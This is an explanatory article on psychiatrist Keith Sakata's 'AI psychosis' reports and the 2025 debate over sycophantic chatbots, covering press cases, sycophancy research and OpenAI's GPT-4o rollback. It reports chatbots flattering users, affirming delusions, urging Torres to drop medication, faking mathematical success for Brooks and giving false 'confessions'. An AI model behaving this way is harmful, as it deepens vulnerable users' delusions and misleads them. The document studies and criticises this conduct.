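# Keith Sakata's "AI psychosis" reports in the 2025 debate over sycophantic chatbots

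## What did Keith Sakata report in August 2025?

Keith Sakata is a psychiatrist at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), known for his reports of patients who became psychotic during heavy use of AI chatbots such as ChatGPT. On 11 August 2025 he wrote in a thread on X that he had seen twelve people hospitalized that year after "losing touch with reality because of AI." In April, OpenAI had withdrawn an update to GPT-4o, one of ChatGPT's models, because it flattered people. Newspapers had also carried stories of delusional chatbot users for months, but many of these came from relatives or the users themselves. Sakata was a doctor describing his own patients, and he offered an explanation of how a chatbot might contribute to someone's hospitalization.

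Sakata's title varied from one report to the next. *Research Psychiatrist Warns He’s Seeing a Wave of AI Psychosis*, Harrison Dupré's article for the technology site Futurism, calls him a research psychiatrist. *AI Psychosis* (2025), a Medscape article for physicians, more exactly describes him as a PGY-4 resident, a doctor in the fourth year of specialist training after medical school. He also works with technology companies on how their models behave in mental health conversations. According to *Chatbots may not be causing psychosis, but they’re probably making it worse*, a Slow Boring interview from the same month as his thread, this work includes advising on safety benchmarks and red-teaming, which means deliberately trying to make a model misbehave. He therefore knew the systems better than most clinicians and had a professional stake in the subject.

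Psychosis is a loss of contact with shared reality. It can involve delusions (fixed false beliefs that persist despite contrary evidence), hallucinations (seeing or hearing things that are not there) or disorganized thinking. The psychiatrist James MacCabe told Time that people who develop delusions think their delusions are reality. In The Philadelphia Inquirer's *What is ‘AI psychosis’ and how can ChatGPT affect your mental health?* (2025), which carries a Washington Post text, Sakata described psychosis as a symptom with many possible triggers, including drug use, trauma, sleep deprivation, fever and schizophrenia.

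"AI psychosis" is a popular label for psychotic symptoms that appear or worsen during heavy chatbot use. It is not in any diagnostic manual. Ashleigh Golden, a Stanford psychologist the Post interviewed, still thought it described a real pattern, in which chatbots reinforce messianic, grandiose, religious or romantic delusions. Some clinicians prefer "AI-associated psychosis", which leaves the direction of causation open.

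### The argument of the thread

Sakata began by explaining psychosis in general. He wrote that the brain predicts reality, checks the prediction, and updates its beliefs, and that psychosis happens when the update fails. For example, someone who suspects that a neighbour is spying on him would normally drop the idea after a few uneventful weeks. Someone with psychosis would keep believing it, and might even take those weeks as proof of how careful the neighbour is. This explanation is a simplified version of predictive processing, an influential family of theories in neuroscience. Sakata gave no evidence that the update step had failed in his twelve patients.

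A language model becomes involved when the checking should happen. It produces text by predicting the next word from the words before it, including whatever the user has typed. If a man writes that a higher power has chosen him for a mission, the model's reply builds on that claim, and its next reply builds on both the claim and the first reply. Sakata called the result a "hallucinatory mirror".

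In Sakata's account, training tilts the model towards agreement. Prediction alone would not, since a text in which a man announces his mission could just as well continue with a worried friend's answer. Developers collect people's ratings of a model's answers and turn them into a reward signal, a score that makes higher-rated responses more likely. People tend to rate agreement highly, and Sakata cited a study by the AI company Anthropic on this point. Such training produces sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy or the user's interest. He cited the April update of GPT-4o as the most visible case. The Medscape article describes independent support for this part of his account, a study of 11 popular models which found that they affirmed users' actions 50% more often than humans did.

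By December Sakata was describing this more loosely, telling Medscape that models give the response "most statistically likely to keep the conversation going." This conflates predicting the next word with prolonging the conversation. Next-word prediction doesn't inherently favour longer conversations, so any such tendency has to come from training or product design. Some companies do design for it. A Harvard Business School working paper, which Medscape also describes, found that many companion chatbots answer a user's goodbye with guilt, neediness or hints of what the user will miss, and that these tactics raised continued engagement by up to 14 times. But companion apps are a different product from the general-purpose assistants that Sakata's thread focused on.

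Sakata next noted that delusions borrow from the culture of their time, and that people have long believed the radio or television was sending them secret messages. A patient who was sure in 2025 that ChatGPT had singled him out might have believed the same of his television in 1995. If so, the presence of a chatbot in a delusion is not evidence that the chatbot caused it, which is in tension with Sakata's earlier points. But a television cannot answer its viewer, and Sakata replied in the Slow Boring interview that a chatbot is available around the clock and "tells you exactly what you want to hear."

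Most of the people he had seen also had other factors involved, such as sleep loss, drugs or a mood episode (a spell of mania or depression). AI was "the trigger", he wrote, "but not the gun." He added that everyone is vulnerable, because the intuition and abstract thinking that make people brilliant can also lead them into psychosis.

### Cause, trigger or accelerant

In his first post, Sakata attributed twelve hospitalizations to AI ("because of AI"), but in the seventh he wrote that AI unmasks psychosis and, as far as is known, does not cause it. The first post may be worded more strongly partly because it had to make people read on. But the wordings also differ on what would have happened without the chatbot. If AI unmasks an existing illness, the illness would probably have surfaced anyway, perhaps months later and in another form. Calling AI a trigger gives it a larger causal role,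 because without it the person might have got through a bad month of sleeplessness and stayed well.

In an interview with Slow Boring, Sakata said that "A.I. isn't causing psychosis" but that chatbots accelerate it and make it more severe in people who are already vulnerable. He had made the same distinction on the technology talk show TBPN two days after the thread. TBPN Digest's *UCSF psychiatrist Dr. Keith Sakata has seen 12 AI-related hospitalizations* (2025) summarizes his view that chatbots speed up and intensify episodes in people already weakened by lack of sleep, substance use or acute stress.

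One of Sakata's two comparisons was to folie à deux, a delusion shared by two people who reinforce it in each other. In his account, the user brings an early delusion, the chatbot validates it and adds to it, and after long enough "it starts to hallucinate, too." This gives the chatbot a larger role than the mirror metaphor did, since a mirror adds nothing of its own. The comparison is loose, because both people in folie à deux hold the belief, while his account does not require a language model to believe anything.

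Sakata also compared chatbots to cigarettes, which raise the risk of lung cancer but do not give it to every smoker. He meant this as a limit on his claim, but smoking is a textbook example of a cause. In medicine, a factor counts as a cause if some cases would not have happened, or would have come later, without it, even if it is not enough by itself. By that standard, Sakata's interviews show that he thinks chatbots cause some of the harm. He rejects the stronger idea that a chatbot can make a person psychotic without any other vulnerability. He also had much weaker evidence than there is for tobacco, since he had only twelve admissions rather than decades of research comparing smokers with non-smokers.

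### The twelve patients

All twelve patients had severe psychotic symptoms and entered inpatient psychiatric care after a medical screening. Slow Boring reported that many had risk factors that predated the episode: mental illness, substance use, or physical states such as pregnancy and infection. The Medscape article adds that stress, poor sleep and isolation were common in the days before the symptoms escalated. The patients had all recently used a chatbot obsessively, exchanging hundreds of messages with it.

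Most of the patients told Sakata about their chatbot use themselves and showed him transcripts on their phones or, in one case, a printout. For the rest, he relied on relatives, who said the patient had used AI to develop a deeply held theory before the break with reality. He also drew on accounts from roommates and outpatient clinicians. Psychiatrists ordinarily gather such accounts because a patient in an acute episode may be a poor witness. In some cases, though, this meant his knowledge of the chats was second-hand.

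The strongest support for Sakata's account is how quickly symptoms seemed to intensify, in several cases within a few days of sustained chatbot use. First-episode psychosis, a person's first period of psychotic illness, usually builds slowly, and *AI Psychosis* compares Sakata's observation with a Yale study that found an average of about 22 months between the earliest changes and the full episode. But the 22 months run from the first faint signs, while the few days cover only the final worsening, so a patient could have had both. Stimulants, mania and sleeplessness can also bring on psychosis within days without a chatbot, and Sakata had listed these among the factors in his cases.

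The total later grew a little. In December 2025 The Wall Street Journal reported that he had also treated three people as outpatients.

Sakata stressed on TBPN that his count of twelve covered only his own caseload. Slow Boring described the twelve as a relatively small fraction of the people he treats, but the size of that fraction is not public. It matters a great deal, because it has to be compared with how common heavy chatbot use is among similar people. Suppose, with invented figures, that a hospital doctor admits 120 people with psychosis in seven months, and that one in ten people of their age in the city spends hours a day with a chatbot. About twelve of the 120 would then be heavy users even if chatbots had no effect on anyone. If only one in a hundred people in the city used them so heavily, twelve would be ten times the number expected by chance. ChatGPT alone had about 700 million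 weekly users that August, so coincidence is a serious alternative explanation.

Sakata also had no comparison group, so it is hard to tell whether the heavy chatbot use or the psychosis came first. Karthik Sarma, another UCSF psychiatry resident, calls this a "chicken and egg" problem in UCSF's *Psychiatrists hope chat logs can reveal the secrets of AI psychosis*. He gives the example of a patient who takes a lot of showers during manic episodes. The showers are an early sign of the mania but don't cause it. Sarma suggests in UCSF Magazine's *Can AI Cause Psychosis?* that heavy chatbot use may likewise be a symptom, because some people may turn to chatbots more as an episode begins and talk about their delusions there. Another possibility, close to Sakata's own view, is that the episode was coming anyway and the chatbot made it earlier or worse.

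Dated chat logs could help separate these possibilities by showing whether the user or the model first brought up the mission, and whether the odd ideas came before or after the long nights of typing. Sakata saw some transcripts, but none is public. He also has not described the twelve patients in a case series, in which doctors give each patient's history, treatment and outcome. The first peer-reviewed case from UCSF had other authors.

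The number could also be too low. Sakata knew of these cases because a patient or relative mentioned the chatbot, so he would have missed any in which nobody did. Unlike most of the viral stories, his report came from a clinician who had examined the people concerned and, in most cases, seen what they had been reading. Doctors often first notice a drug's side effects through small clusters like this one, which are a good reason to start counting cases properly but a poor basis for estimating how common the problem is.

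### What he wanted done

His simplest proposal was that clinicians ask about AI use the way they ask about alcohol or sleep. Asking takes almost no effort, and heavy use is worth knowing about even if it is only an early symptom of psychosis and not a cause.

The proposal for the companies was a second AI system to monitor the first. TBPN Digest lists this among Sakata's key points, though its fuller summary does not make clear who on the programme voiced it. The monitor would detect abnormal conversations, such as one that makes less and less sense after thousands of prompts, and step in with a reality check. The idea fits his diagnosis well, because the chatting model has to continue the text it is given, while a separate monitor can be used only to judge whether that text has gone wrong. The obvious difficulty is scale. A monitor that wrongly flagged one in a thousand of 700 million weekly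 users would interrupt 700,000 people a week, many of them presumably writing novels or playing long role-playing games.

Sakata also wanted products to lead people towards human care. Drawing on his advisory work for Sunflower Sober, an addiction-recovery startup, he argued that developers should know why users have come, plan for warning signs such as thoughts of self-harm, and guide users to a therapist or other people instead of more chatting. He conceded that this is harder for a general-purpose chatbot, because people use it for all kinds of reasons.

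It is uncertain how many people use chatbots for comfort. Sakata estimated that 15 to 40 percent of users turn to them for emotional or coping reasons, and on TBPN he cited a figure of about 30 percent for Anthropic's chatbot Claude. Anthropic had reported in June that only 3 percent of Claude conversations were emotional or therapeutic, as The Philadelphia Inquirer noted. Both Claude figures could be true, because the first counts users and the second counts conversations, and a user may ask for comfort in only one conversation out of thirty. Neither figure is the most important one for psychosis, since the patients Sakata described stood out for the length and intensity of their use, and at least some had been working on a theory.

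Sakata did not want chatbots banned. He compared them to cars, which society regulates rather than bans because of crashes. On TBPN he said that seat belts and drunk-driving laws came only after people understood how cars failed, and that AI safeguards would follow the same course, though new models appear faster than researchers can study the old ones. He did not yet endorse chatbots as a therapy in their own right. He recommended that worried families keep up human contact, watch for paranoia or disordered thinking, and call 911 or the 988 crisis line in an acute emergency.

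Sakata called for chatbots to be less sycophantic, the change most central to his argument, in *The human face of 'AI psychosis'*, an episode of the Canadian radio programme and podcast White Coat, Black Art. He had described the obstacle in his original thread, where he wrote that companies face a "brutal choice" between keeping users happy, even if that reinforces false beliefs, and risking losing them.

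## Who else was warning about chatbots and delusions, and how did their claims differ?

Søren Dinesen Østergaard, a psychiatrist at Aarhus University in Denmark, warned about this before Sakata did. In August 2023, nine months after ChatGPT's release, he published an editorial in *Schizophrenia Bulletin* asking whether chatbots could bring on delusions in people prone to psychosis. He had been trying ChatGPT himself, and in Aarhus University's *Professor sees urgent need for research on AI chatbots* he recalls that his worry began as a gut feeling.

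Østergaard argued that chatting with such a system feels so much like talking to a person that users easily imagine one at the other end, even though they know it is a machine. He thought this conflict might feed delusions in people already prone to them. Users also cannot see how the system works, which leaves room for paranoid explanations. Someone who gets an uncannily apt answer may conclude that a person is steering the replies. Østergaard made up examples of what a doctor might one day hear, and Dolan (2025), in *ChatGPT psychosis?*, recounts two of them: a patient who thinks a foreign intelligence agency is spying through the chatbot, and another who believes he has devised a plan with ChatGPT to save the planet. Nobody had verified a real case at that point, so his claim was still a hypothesis.

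Two years later, Østergaard (2025) returned to the question in *Generative Artificial Intelligence Chatbots and Delusions: From Guesswork to Emerging Cases*. Users, relatives and journalists had been emailing him about episodes like the ones he had imagined, and monthly views of his first editorial had risen from about 100 to more than 1,300. According to The Decoder's *Psychiatrist warns of AI-driven delusions as OpenAI's Sam Altman admits risks*, he saw the flattering GPT-4o update of 25 April 2025 as a turning point.

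The timing is weaker evidence than it looks. Page views measure readership, and many readers probably found the editorial through the newspapers. The update was also live for only about three days, while The New York Times' *They Asked an A.I. Chatbot Questions. The Answers Sent Them Spiraling* (2025) described experiences from before and after it. Sycophancy in general could still have contributed, since the withdrawn update was an extreme version of it. Vie McCoy, the chief technology officer of an AI research firm, told the Times that she had given 38 models prompts suggestive of psychosis, such as a user's claim to be divine. GPT-4o affirmed such claims 68 percent of the time.

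Like Sakata, Østergaard blamed the sycophancy that chatbots learn from user feedback. He called chatbots "belief-confirmers" and stressed that they do this with no other person there to object. He made a stronger claim about causation than Sakata did, telling Aarhus University that he was "quite certain" of a causal link. But he also called his personal opinion "quite uninteresting" because the hypothesis had to be tested.

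Østergaard proposed that clinicians publish case reports, that researchers interview patients about their experience, and that experimenters measure what happens to volunteers' thoughts, mood and brain activity as they chat. Some of these experiments would vary how readily the chatbot agrees. Because the researcher, not the patient's state of mind, would decide who gets the agreeable chatbot, they could test whether its agreeableness has an effect, which Sakata's twelve admissions cannot show. No ethics committee would let anyone try to induce psychosis, though, so the experiments would have to measure smaller effects, such as how firmly a volunteer comes to hold an odd belief. Østergaard did not want regulators to wait for the results. He called the market a "Wild West", asked for stricter safety requirements, and advised people prone to mental illness to be very cautious with chatbots.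 He has since led a search of the records of nearly 54,000 Danish patients, which Aarhus University's *New research* describes.

### What the newspapers could document

Reporters were also receiving emails at the same time as Østergaard, in some cases because ChatGPT had told users to alert the press. This sample favours people who had dramatic stories and wanted to tell them, but many of them kept their chat logs, so reporters could read what the chatbot had written.

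Eugene Torres, a 42-year-old accountant in Manhattan, had used ChatGPT for spreadsheets and legal advice. In May 2025, soon after a difficult breakup, he asked it about simulation theory, the idea that the world is a digital copy run by a powerful computer. ChatGPT asked whether reality had ever seemed to glitch. He answered that it hadn't really, but that he did feel something was wrong with the world. It soon told him he was one of the "Breakers", souls placed inside false systems to wake them. For about a week he chatted for up to 16 hours a day. He followed ChatGPT's advice to give up his sleeping pills and anti-anxiety medication, take more ketamine and cut ties with friends and family. It also told him that he would not fall from a 19-storey building if he truly believed he could fly.

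The technology writer John Gruber (2025) objected on the day the story appeared. He saw plenty of evidence that ChatGPT had fed Torres's delusions but none that it had caused them. Gruber noted that Torres had raised the simulation himself and that a man taking those drugs did not sound stable to begin with. The first point is true but proves little, since wondering about the premise of *The Matrix* is not a delusion, and ChatGPT supplied the Breakers. The point about the drugs is stronger, because ketamine can cause psychotic symptoms by itself. But Torres took more of it on the chatbot's instructions, so the drug may have been one way the chatbot harmed him. The statement that he had no relevant history of mental illness came from Torres and his mother.

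The fullest chat log belongs to Allan Brooks, a 47-year-old corporate recruiter near Toronto. *Chatbots can go into a delusional spiral. Here's how it happens*, an August 2025 New York Times investigation that the Indian newspaper DT Next reprinted, tells his story. Brooks gave the reporters his entire ChatGPT history. It began when he asked ChatGPT to explain pi, after his son showed him a video about it, and grew over 21 days and 300 hours into a supposed new branch of mathematics that could break the encryption protecting global payments. ChatGPT drafted warnings for him to send to security agencies. He asked it for a reality check more than 50 times, and each time it reassured him.

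The Times showed parts of the log to outside experts. The mathematician Terence Tao found that the formulas confused the technical meanings of terms with their everyday ones, and that ChatGPT had faked success when its code made little progress. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, compared chatbots to improvising actors, who build on whatever the scene already contains. She thought a memory feature introduced in February may have made this worse, because new chats no longer started from nothing. The feature's arrival also coincided with the rise in reports, so it is another possible cause besides the one Østergaard inferred from the timing.

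Brooks broke free of the delusion by describing his discovery to another chatbot, Google's Gemini, which said it was almost certainly false. The reporters then gave Gemini and Anthropic's Claude excerpts from his ChatGPT conversation, using fewer than 20 messages each time, and asked for the next reply. Both encouraged Brooks much as ChatGPT had, even though Gemini had been sceptical when he
 described the whole story in a single message. This is better evidence for the effect of a long conversation than any patient's recollection, although it comes from one man's chats.

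It is less clear that Brooks was psychotic. Nina Vasan, a Stanford psychiatrist who read hundreds of pages of the log, saw signs of a manic episode with psychotic features and thought his increased cannabis use was significant. His therapist, who first saw him in July, after the belief had collapsed, did not think he was psychotic or clinically delusional. Brooks dropped his belief when Gemini contradicted it, which gives the therapist's view some support. He may have been sane but misled by a persuasive chatbot for three weeks. Either way, he was harmed, and he told Michigan Public (2026) that he had suicidal thoughts afterwards. Another user, James, was still trying to rescue his chatbot when he read about Brooks and recognized himself.

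Jacob Irwin's illness is much better documented. The Wall Street Journal's *He Had Dangerous Delusions. ChatGPT Admitted It Made Them Worse* (2025) reports that Irwin, a 30-year-old IT worker in Wisconsin, asked ChatGPT to find flaws in his theory of faster-than-light travel. ChatGPT told him the theory was sound. When he told it he hoped he wasn't crazy, it replied, "Crazy people don't stop to ask, 'Am I crazy?'" On 26 May his mother took him to an emergency room, where doctors diagnosed a severe manic episode with psychotic symptoms. He later spent 17 days in hospital. Irwin is autistic and had no earlier diagnosis of mental illness.

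The Journal had the hospital's assessment of Irwin, his mother's account and all his chats from 1 May onward. But he had begun discussing the theory in March, so the review left out the weeks in which the idea took shape. He also had another manic episode in late June. If he had already stopped using ChatGPT by then, the relapse would suggest an underlying mood disorder, though the chats might still have triggered it. The Journal doesn't report when he deleted the app.

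The "admission" in the headline is very weak evidence of what went wrong, because a model asked to explain a failure will produce a plausible account of one. Irwin's mother typed "please self-report what went wrong", and ChatGPT replied that it had failed to interrupt what could resemble a manic episode. ChatGPT had also told Torres that it had manipulated twelve other people, and he believed it. Jared Moore, a computer scientist at Stanford, saw that confession as more sycophancy.

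The reporters did not describe a full medical history in any of these three cases. They had more of the history of Stein-Erik Soelberg, who killed his mother and himself in August 2025 after ChatGPT had endorsed his suspicions of her for months. The Wall Street Journal's *A Troubled Man, His Chatbot and a Murder-Suicide in Old Greenwich* (2025) drew on 72 pages of police records, which showed alcoholism and suicide attempts going back years before ChatGPT existed. Its reporters lacked the complete chat log and worked from nearly 23 hours of videos that Soelberg had posted. Sakata reviewed Soelberg's social media accounts for the Journal and found themes of persecution and messianic mission typical of psychosis.

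Researchers also used these stories as data. Managed Healthcare Executive (2025) reports that the psychiatrist Hamilton Morrin and colleagues based an early academic analysis on news articles about 17 cases from April to June. The newspaper stories, Østergaard's second editorial and Morrin's paper drew partly on the same coverage, but a reader who saw all three in the same month could easily have taken them for independent evidence.

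### Suleyman's fear of Seemingly Conscious AI

Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, joined the debate on 19 August with *Seemingly Conscious AI is Coming* (Suleyman, 2025). He mentioned a growing "psychosis risk", but his central worry was political. He feared that many people would believe so strongly that AI was conscious that they would campaign for its rights, welfare and even citizenship. He saw users who fell in love with a chatbot or took it for God as early signs of this.

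Suleyman used the term "Seemingly Conscious AI" for a system that shows all the outward signs of consciousness, though he assumed it would not actually be conscious. It would speak fluently and with empathy, remember its past with the user, claim to have experiences, and seem to pursue its own goals. He thought developers could build one within two or three years, mostly from existing technology. Because nobody can observe another being's consciousness directly, he expected its claims of suffering to be very hard to rebut.

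Suleyman called the arrival of such systems "inevitable and unwelcome". *Microsoft AI CEO Suleyman is worried about ‘AI psychosis’* (Nolan, 2025) reports that the neuroscientist Anil Seth agreed they were unwelcome but replied that they were a design choice. Suleyman partly concedes this, since he also writes that such an AI will appear only if someone engineers it. He expects someone to do so because anyone with a laptop and access to a commercial model could. If he is right, rules for large companies would reduce the number of such systems but not prevent them all.

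Suleyman argued that companies should not claim or suggest that their AI is conscious. The AI should always present itself as an AI, and should never claim to feel emotions such as shame or jealousy, or to want to live autonomously. He also wanted designers to build in "moments of disruption" that break the illusion and remind users they are talking to an AI, perhaps as a legal requirement.

Reminders that users are talking to a chatbot may not work. In a 2026 opinion paper, summarized in UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they’re talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful*, public health researcher Linnea Laestadius and a colleague argued that reminders will do little for people who knowingly seek out a chatbot and could deepen the distress of those who are already isolated. The cases reported in the press also raise doubts. Torres said that a message urging him to get mental help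 had appeared and then vanished, and ChatGPT dismissed it as the panicked work of "the Pattern". Brooks was mistaken about mathematics, and he could have accepted that ChatGPT had no feelings while still trusting its calculations. Emphasizing that it is a machine could even add to its authority. Soelberg asked ChatGPT to assess his mental state because he wanted an objective third party, and it put his risk of delusion near zero.

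Suleyman has commercial interests on both sides of the question. His team has tried to give Microsoft's assistant Copilot humour, empathy and a more human voice, all of which make a system seem more like a person. But *Microsoft AI CEO's "Seemingly Conscious AI Risk"*, a critique of a later paper he co-wrote, points out that legal protection for AI systems would be expensive for the companies that build them.

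### How the claims differ

There is little sign that these writers were answering one another, although they published close together. The journal accepted Østergaard's second editorial on 26 July, 16 days before Sakata's thread, so Østergaard could not have drawn on the thread. Suleyman published his essay eight days after the thread and named neither psychiatrist in it. Sakata and Suleyman appear together in the Journal's article on Soelberg only because the reporters quoted both.

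They were also worried about different harms. Sakata and Østergaard were concerned with an illness that can put someone in hospital. The newspapers covered a wider range of harms, including divorces, an arrest and deaths, and wrote about people like Brooks who may never have been ill. Suleyman worried mainly that the mistaken belief that chatbots are conscious would spread through society, and most of the people who hold it could be healthy. Fixing one problem would not necessarily fix the other. A chatbot could contradict grandiose theories and still seem conscious. Irwin could also have been told that his physics was sound by a chatbot that never mentioned feelings.

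Østergaard confined his warning mostly to people prone to mental illness. Sakata also found prior risk factors in most of his patients, though he added that everyone is vulnerable. Suleyman wrote that the risk would not stop at people already in danger, but gave no evidence. Press articles on Torres, Brooks and Irwin all stress the lack of a relevant psychiatric history. This may be weak evidence for Suleyman's claim, because people having a first episode of psychosis never have a history of it, including those who would have fallen ill without a chatbot. The computer scientist Stevie Chancellor said in Scientific American's *Truth, Romance and the Divine* that AI can spark the downward spiral but does not create the biological conditions that make someone prone to delusions.

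A chatbot can be a catalyst that sets off psychosis, an amplifier that worsens it, a co-author that builds the story with the user and urges action, or the object of the delusion. Sakata mostly described an amplifier, and sometimes a catalyst. Østergaard suspected both. Suleyman was concerned with the chatbot as object, which fits Soelberg's belief that his chatbot had a soul but has little to do with Brooks's mathematics. The transcripts most strongly support the co-author role, which is the closest to Sakata's comparison with folie à deux. ChatGPT gave Torres his identity as a Breaker and drafted Brooks's letters to the authorities. It also wrote more than eleven words for every one that Brooks wrote in their chats.

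## What did the GPT-4o rollback reveal, and what did OpenAI change?

Sakata and Østergaard both blamed the sycophancy that chatbots learn from people's approval. Researchers had described that process long before spring 2025, and OpenAI's explanation of its withdrawn update is an unusually detailed inside account of it.

### How training produces sycophancy

Developers usually train a chatbot in three stages. First, the model learns to predict the next word in a very large body of text. Then they fine-tune it on examples of good answers. In the last stage, preference training, people compare pairs of answers, and a second model, called the preference model, learns to predict their choices. Its predictions provide the reward signal for training the chatbot.

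The Anthropic research that Sakata cited is Sharma, Tong and colleagues' *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023). He dated it to October 2024, but it appeared in October 2023, eighteen months before OpenAI's update. Sharma and colleagues tested five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, and all five were sycophantic. When a user doubted an answer and asked "Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98 percent of questions.

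To find out why, Sharma and colleagues analysed 15,000 pairs of answers that people had compared for Anthropic. Agreement with the user's views was one of the best predictors of which answer people chose, although truthfulness also helped and no single feature changed the odds by much. The researchers then used the preference model for Claude 2 to score corrections of misconceptions against convincing endorsements of them. The endorsement scored higher than a bare correction 95 percent of the time. A correction with an explanation usually outscored the endorsement, but on the hardest misconceptions the endorsement still scored higher 45 percent of the time. This was a stress test, since the researchers had picked each endorsement as the best of 4,096 attempts.

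However, most sycophancy probably starts before preference training. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) measured sycophancy in three small open models after every training stage. By the end of fine-tuning, the models already showed at least 92 percent of the sycophancy they would show after preference training, which raised the score in only four of nine comparisons. Even before fine-tuning, they sided with a user's stated opinion about 72 percent of the time, compared with about 50 percent by chance. So next-word prediction does lean towards agreement, which supports Sakata's account. But these models learned from fixed preference data, and the results may not apply to a much larger model trained on live feedback from ChatGPT users.

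Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when preference training increases sycophancy. In their idealized model, training multiplies the probability of each reply by e<sup>βr</sup>, where r is the reply's reward and β is how strongly training favors higher rewards, and then rescales the probabilities to sum to one. Flattery therefore becomes more common if flattering replies tend to earn more reward than corrections, and less common if they earn less. The sycophancy itself can come from earlier training, and preference training has little to amplify in a model that almost never flatters to begin with.

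### The April update

OpenAI began releasing the new version of GPT-4o on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. By Sunday the company could see that something was wrong. According to *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI's post-mortem of 2 May, the model was validating doubts, fuelling anger and urging impulsive actions as well as flattering people. Late on Sunday staff changed the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before every conversation. On Monday 28 April they began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

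In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said only that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback." In the post-mortem, it explained that the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own, including better use of memory, fresher data, and a new reward signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. OpenAI believed that together these changes had weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

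An invented example shows how that can happen. Suppose a careful reply scores 0.8 on the main reward and 0.3 on user approval, while a flattering reply scores 0.5 and 0.9. If approval has a fifth of the weight, the careful reply scores higher overall, 0.70 to 0.58. If approval has half, the flattering reply scores higher, 0.70 to 0.55. The flattering reply comes out ahead once approval has more than a third of the weight. Suppose also that a quarter of the model's replies were flattering before this training, and that β is 10 in the formula from Shapira and colleagues. With the same user ratings, flattery then falls to about 9 percent of replies if approval has a fifth of the weight and rises to about 60 percent if it has half.

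OpenAI's A/B test missed the problem because it measured much the same thing as the new training signal. Before the release, the company gave the new model to a small group of users and compared their thumbs-up ratings, preferences and usage with those of other users. The group liked the model, as would be expected if it had learned to please people. Some of OpenAI's expert testers had said the model "felt" slightly off, but the company released it anyway because the numbers were good. Its launch checks included no test for sycophancy, even though staff had been discussing the risk in GPT-4o for some time.

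OpenAI called the launch "the wrong call". It promised to add sycophancy tests to its launch process and to let behaviour problems block a release even when the metrics look good. These changes are sensible, but the diagnosis behind them is less certain. OpenAI described it as an early assessment and published no experiment that removed the thumbs signal while keeping the update's other changes. It had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, as Helen Toner suspected, but had no evidence of a broad effect.

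The rollback also restored an earlier version of GPT-4o that still tended to be sycophantic. Eugene Torres's conversations about the Breakers took place in May, after the rollback was complete.

### Reminders, a reversal and rerouting

On 4 August, a week before Sakata's thread, OpenAI admitted in *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) that GPT-4o had sometimes failed to recognize "signs of delusion or emotional dependency". It also introduced reminders to take a break during long sessions, a mild version of the interruptions that Suleyman advocated two weeks later. In a pop-up, OpenAI asked users whether this was a good time for a break and offered a button marked "Keep chatting". The reminder would presumably not stop someone who believes he has a mission to save humanity, since he could press the button and continue.

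Days later OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT without notice. Many users were upset, which Roytburg (2025), in *Sam Altman admits OpenAI ‘totally screwed up’ its GPT-5 launch*, attributes to the new model's colder persona. Willison (2025), a programmer who followed the changes on his blog, reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised on Reddit to bring GPT-4o back for subscribers, and that all paying users could select it again by 12 August. That was one day after Sakata had written of the companies' "brutal choice" and eight days after OpenAI had acknowledged the model's failures with delusional users.

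OpenAI next kept GPT-4o available but moved some of its conversations to other models. OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025), from 2 September, announced that ChatGPT would send sensitive conversations to reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer. By 28 September the company was testing this, and its head of ChatGPT, Nick Turley, said in a statement reproduced by Willison that the system switches models one message at a time and only temporarily. This is the nearest OpenAI came to the separate monitor Sakata proposed. However, the system looks for "sensitive and emotional topics", so it might have missed much of what Allan Brooks wrote, since he spent most of his three weeks talking about mathematics.

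### What the October figures measure

On 3 October OpenAI updated GPT-5 with help from more than 170 clinicians, who wrote ideal answers, rated responses or gave advice. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gives an example of the intended behaviour, in which a user writes that aircraft are stealing his thoughts. ChatGPT takes his fear seriously, tells him that no aircraft can do this, and suggests contacting a crisis line or a trusted friend. It ends by inviting him to keep talking.

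The company reported three results for conversations involving psychosis, mania and similar symptoms.

| What OpenAI tested | Compared with | Who judged | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difficult conversations in real ChatGPT use | GPT-5 of 15 August | OpenAI's own estimate | 65% fewer failing responses |
| 677 responses to difficult conversations | GPT-4o | Psychiatrists and psychologists | 39% fewer undesired responses |
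| More than 1,000 difficult test conversations | GPT-5 of 15 August | An AI grader | Acceptable responses up from 27% to 92% |

The jump from 27 to 92 percent is the least informative about ordinary use. The *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) says OpenAI built this test around cases its existing models were getting wrong. The August model was therefore bound to score badly, and a different model would probably have done better on those cases even if it was no better overall. OpenAI also defined what counted as a good answer and trained the new model to meet that definition.

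The production figure is closer to what users experience, but conversations that show signs of psychosis or mania are hard to find. OpenAI estimated that 0.07 percent of weekly users show possible signs of either, and at rates that low even a good detector flags many conversations by mistake.

People with relevant training judged the answers behind the clinicians' figure, so I would expect it to be the most trustworthy of the three if the company did not control it.

 

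Those clinicians agreed on whether a response was acceptable only 71 to 77 percent of the time, while two people answering by coin toss would agree about half the time. That much disagreement does not erase an average difference across hundreds of responses, but it makes the exact size of the improvement uncertain. The 39 percent reduction is also relative, so a failure rate of 50 percent would fall to about 30 percent.

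### Independent tests

In *Evaluation of large language model chatbot responses to psychotic prompts*, Shen, Hamati and colleagues (2026) ran a test that OpenAI did not design. They wrote 79 messages that a person with psychosis might plausibly send, and matched each with a similar message without psychotic content. They gave all 158 to GPT-5, GPT-4o and the free version of ChatGPT, each in a new conversation. Two clinicians rated every reply from 0 (completely appropriate) to 2 (completely inappropriate), and the researchers used the lower rating when the two differed by a point.

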